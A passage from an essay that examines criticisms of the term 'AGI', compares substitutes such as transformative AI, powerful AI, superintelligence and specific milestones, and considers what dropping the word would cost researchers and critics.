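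The paper's answer about associations is the most convincing, because it applies even to a perfect definition. But the alternative goal of benefiting human beings could also create an illusion of consensus, since people disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as they disagree about AGI. The paper replies that researchers already know how to check whether a technology meets the needs of patients or other users. That is true, but then researchers are judging the technology by those specific needs, and the overarching goal adds little.

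The paper gives many examples but doesn't measure how much harm comes from pursuing AGI as a goal. Researchers who never mention AGI chase benchmarks too. Since 2025, companies that concentrated on general systems have also made rapid progress on the Remote Labor Index, which counts somewhat against spreading resources more evenly. This progress is evidence that the approach produces capable systems, though not that they are the ones people most need.

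### Is general intelligence like phlogiston?

In the 18th century, many chemists believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. They had trouble explaining why metals get heavier when they burn, and Antoine Lavoisier showed that burning things combine with oxygen instead. Physicists also gave up the aether, an invisible medium that was supposed to carry light.

In a post quoted in 4 gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), Vallor calls general intelligence an outmoded concept that "does not refer to anything real", and says that a richer scientific account can better explain what the concept is used to explain. According to the Santa Fe Institute's abstract for a later talk, she wants scientists to help remove the concept from research and policy. She would ask which intelligent capabilities people and the planet need but lack, instead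 of when AGI will arrive.

The comparison is a good argument against using the term to explain why a model does well on many tests. Anyone who says the model does well *because* it has general intelligence is proposing a hidden cause, as the chemists did, and there may be no such single cause. Psychologists still disagree about whether there is one in people.

But as the title of 4 gravitons' reply suggests, "AGI" often describes a result instead. OpenAI's Charter defines it by the work a system can do and doesn't propose any hidden cause. A machine that outperforms people at most paid work may not exist yet, but that doesn't make the term defective, just as "a bridge across the Bering Strait" is a meaningful phrase even though no such bridge exists. Discovering how minds work could not show that there is no such machine to build.

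Vallor could reply that when people hear that a machine does most jobs, they conclude that it must have the intelligence that humans have. That is a good reason to be careful with the word "intelligence", but it isn't evidence that the Charter's definition describes something impossible.

### Is AGI a milestone?

In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a different objection. They say that even if a company built a system that met some definition of AGI, announcing it would give businesses and governments no reason to act differently.

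"AGI is not a milestone" (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025) compares AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear milestone because nobody could miss the explosion and the bomb changed the world almost at once. AGI has neither an unmistakable arrival nor an immediate effect. People disagreed about whether OpenAI's o3 was an AGI when it came out in 2025. A new technology affects the economy only as people adopt it, which took decades for electricity and computers because firms had to reorganize, train workers and develop useful products.

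Kapoor and Narayanan sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a flaw in each. Definitions based on a system's effects describe the world as well as the system. For example, medical researchers run experiments on people. If society never lets an AI do that, the AI can't outperform the researchers, however capable it is. Definitions based on humanlike inner workings are hard to test. Definitions based on benchmarks encourage developers to build systems that pass the tests without being useful.

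Their case is good against the idea that everything changes on the day AGI arrives, but weaker against milestones in general. They accept that AI might one day improve itself very rapidly, that this could have sudden effects, and that the world needs early warning of it. They add that a system could be an AGI without being close to rapid self-improvement, or close to it without being an AGI. So the warning should be about self-improvement, which supports replacing AGI with a better milestone.

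They also don't deny that very capable machines are coming. The reply *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* points out that Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives hand most of their big decisions to AI, and argues that such systems would be AGI, or very nearly, whatever anyone called them.

### The substitutes

**Transformative AI** usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, a definition that the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy proposed in 2016. The term describes what many people care about without comparing machines with people or requiring any single system to do everything. Kapoor and Narayanan use it too, and the Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes them as saying it is "seductive but misguided" to treat AGI as a milestone on the way to transformative AI. But nobody can test before release whether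 a model will be transformative, and people might not notice the transformation for years. Kapoor and Narayanan note that growth in the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3% a year. Even at 3%, an economy grows by only about a third in a decade.

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, **high-level machine intelligence** meant machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. This is clearer than most definitions of AGI, and it includes cost, which matters to employers. But "every task" is so strict that a single exception would delay the date when machines meet the definition. In an earlier survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same term for a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. A reader who compares the two surveys' forecast dates may not realize that they are about different things.

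Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term **powerful AI**. His description includes proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels. Kapoor and Narayanan object that it mixes what a system can do with what people let it do, such as ordering materials and directing experiments. A company could therefore make the same model more or less of a "powerful AI" by changing its permissions. That is a problem for anyone measuring ability, but it could be useful to a safety inspector, who needs to know both what a system can do and what it is allowed to do. The name is also easy to misunderstand, because most people would call today's systems powerful.

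**General-purpose AI** is the term in European law, where it covers models far less able than people. Toner jokes that it is "obviously a totally different thing from artificial general intelligence". The term is useful for regulating existing systems, but not for discussing future ones. Economists also use "general-purpose" to describe technologies such as electricity, where it doesn't refer to intelligence.

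Toner suggests **superintelligence** for anyone who wants a single word for AI far beyond today's. She defines it roughly as AI that is far smarter than humans "in most or all ways", and thinks this is still distant enough for the term to give a useful direction, as "AGI" once did. However, AI could become far smarter than humans in most ways years before it does in all ways. One of her readers says that misleading definitions of superintelligence are already appearing, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think the disagreements behind "AGI" also apply to this term.

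**Specific milestones** are Toner's preferred replacement when someone wants to predict a sudden change. She suggests four, each with a consequence attached:

- fully automated AI research, which could make AI improve very quickly
- AI as adaptable as a person, which could cause huge and permanent job losses
- self-sufficient AI, which would not need people to supply its energy or chips
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration, which should change how people treat it

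These replacements are better than "AGI" for most serious purposes, because a listener knows what to worry about. Some are clearer than others: an outsider could probably tell whether AI still needed people to run its power stations, but there is no accepted test for consciousness. "As adaptable as a person" has the same problem as Chollet's definition, since a system may learn from few examples but at great expense.

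The word "fully" in the research milestone also matters, because even a small share of work left to people limits how much research can speed up. If people still have to do 10% of the work at their old speed, and the rest can't be done at the same time, research can go at most ten times faster, however quickly AI does the other 90%. If people do only 1%, the limit is 100 times. A company that says it has "almost fully" automated its research could mean either.

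### Do new words go the same way?

A new term may be clear only because few people use it yet. In AI, "agent" was once a fairly specialized word. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, quotes two researchers who warned in 1995 that it might become a "noise term". Thirty years later, Bent found two papers at one conference that used it for very different things. One linked several language models to make medical decisions, and the other trained agents to play hide-and-seek.

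Bent would keep the word "agent" but reserve it for systems that affect their environment, pursue goals and keep track of their situation. Systems that qualified would be rated on five scales, such as autonomy. Bent calls the result "agenticness", to avoid confusion with the philosophical idea of agency. An advocacy group had already used "agenticity" and "agentiality" for two other things.

"Generality" has a similar problem, even within one paper. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that researchers should measure a model's generality instead of its intelligence. It first defines generality as average performance across a range of tasks, but later measures it by how tightly a model's successes cluster on the difficulty scale, with a tighter cluster counting as more general. Two models might each do everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing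 harder. If one model's limit is twice as high as the other's, that model does at least as well on every task, but the later formula gives it only about 35% of the other's generality.

These examples don't show that every replacement will fail. "Agent" and "generality" are short, attractive words that companies can apply to almost any product. They would have more trouble stretching the meaning of "completes 80% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index", although the test could become outdated. Descriptions keep their meaning better than names do, partly because they are too clumsy to make good advertising.

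### What would be lost?

A second worry is that people who drop "AGI" will lose touch with 20 years of work that uses it. Cappelen answers that a line of research can survive a change of vocabulary if researchers keep asking the same questions. Doctors once explained illness by an imbalance of four bodily fluids, or humors. They no longer refer to humors, but they still ask what causes diarrhea. Researchers who gave up "AGI" could likewise still ask when machines will do most paid work.

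Old papers would remain easy to find if authors mentioned the earlier term once in new papers. The *American Journal on Mental Retardation* changed its name when its field abandoned that phrase, and its back issues remained usable. The Metaculus forecasts could also continue under another title, because their criteria consist of tests. Documents that depend on the word itself, such as OpenAI's Charter, are harder to deal with, because someone would have to rewrite them and readers would still need to know what they used to say.

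Critics also need a name for what they criticize. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that the term doesn't refer to any particular technology that is about to arrive, and that promises of AGI help to justify huge investments and weaker regulation. They could hardly make that argument without the word, and neither could the AI Now Institute in *The AGI Mythology*. Cappelen allows that someone who has given up a word can still quote it and report what other people say with it. So critics can say that a company used "AGI" to attract investors without accepting that any system is or could be AGI.

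### Giving up a word that others still use

Changing what a word means takes other people's cooperation, but anyone can stop using it on their own. When a lawyer asked Oscar Wilde in court whether a story was blasphemous, he answered that "blasphemous" was not a word of his. If a reporter asks an engineer whether Astra is an AGI, the engineer could say, "I don't use that term, but it can do about a fifth of the freelance projects people have tried it on." Cappelen recommends answers like this, which reject the word but still tell people something they want to know.

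This makes the engineer's statements clearer, but it may make the public conversation worse. Suppose companies make 60 of every 100 statements about AGI, and independent researchers make the other 40. If researchers drop the word from 30 of theirs, companies will have made 60 of the remaining 70, or about 86%. People who search for news about AGI would then hear mostly from companies with products to sell. Researchers could reduce this problem by continuing to answer claims about AGI while leaving the word out of their own predictions.

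Abandoning a term works better when an institution supports it. In 2007 the Association of Social Anthropologists condemned the use of "primitive" to describe tribal peoples, and Cappelen says the field has now nearly abandoned the word. An AI journal could similarly ask authors to replace "AGI" with a description of the system they mean. The policy would not bind companies launching products, but it would make successive surveys of AI researchers easier to compare.
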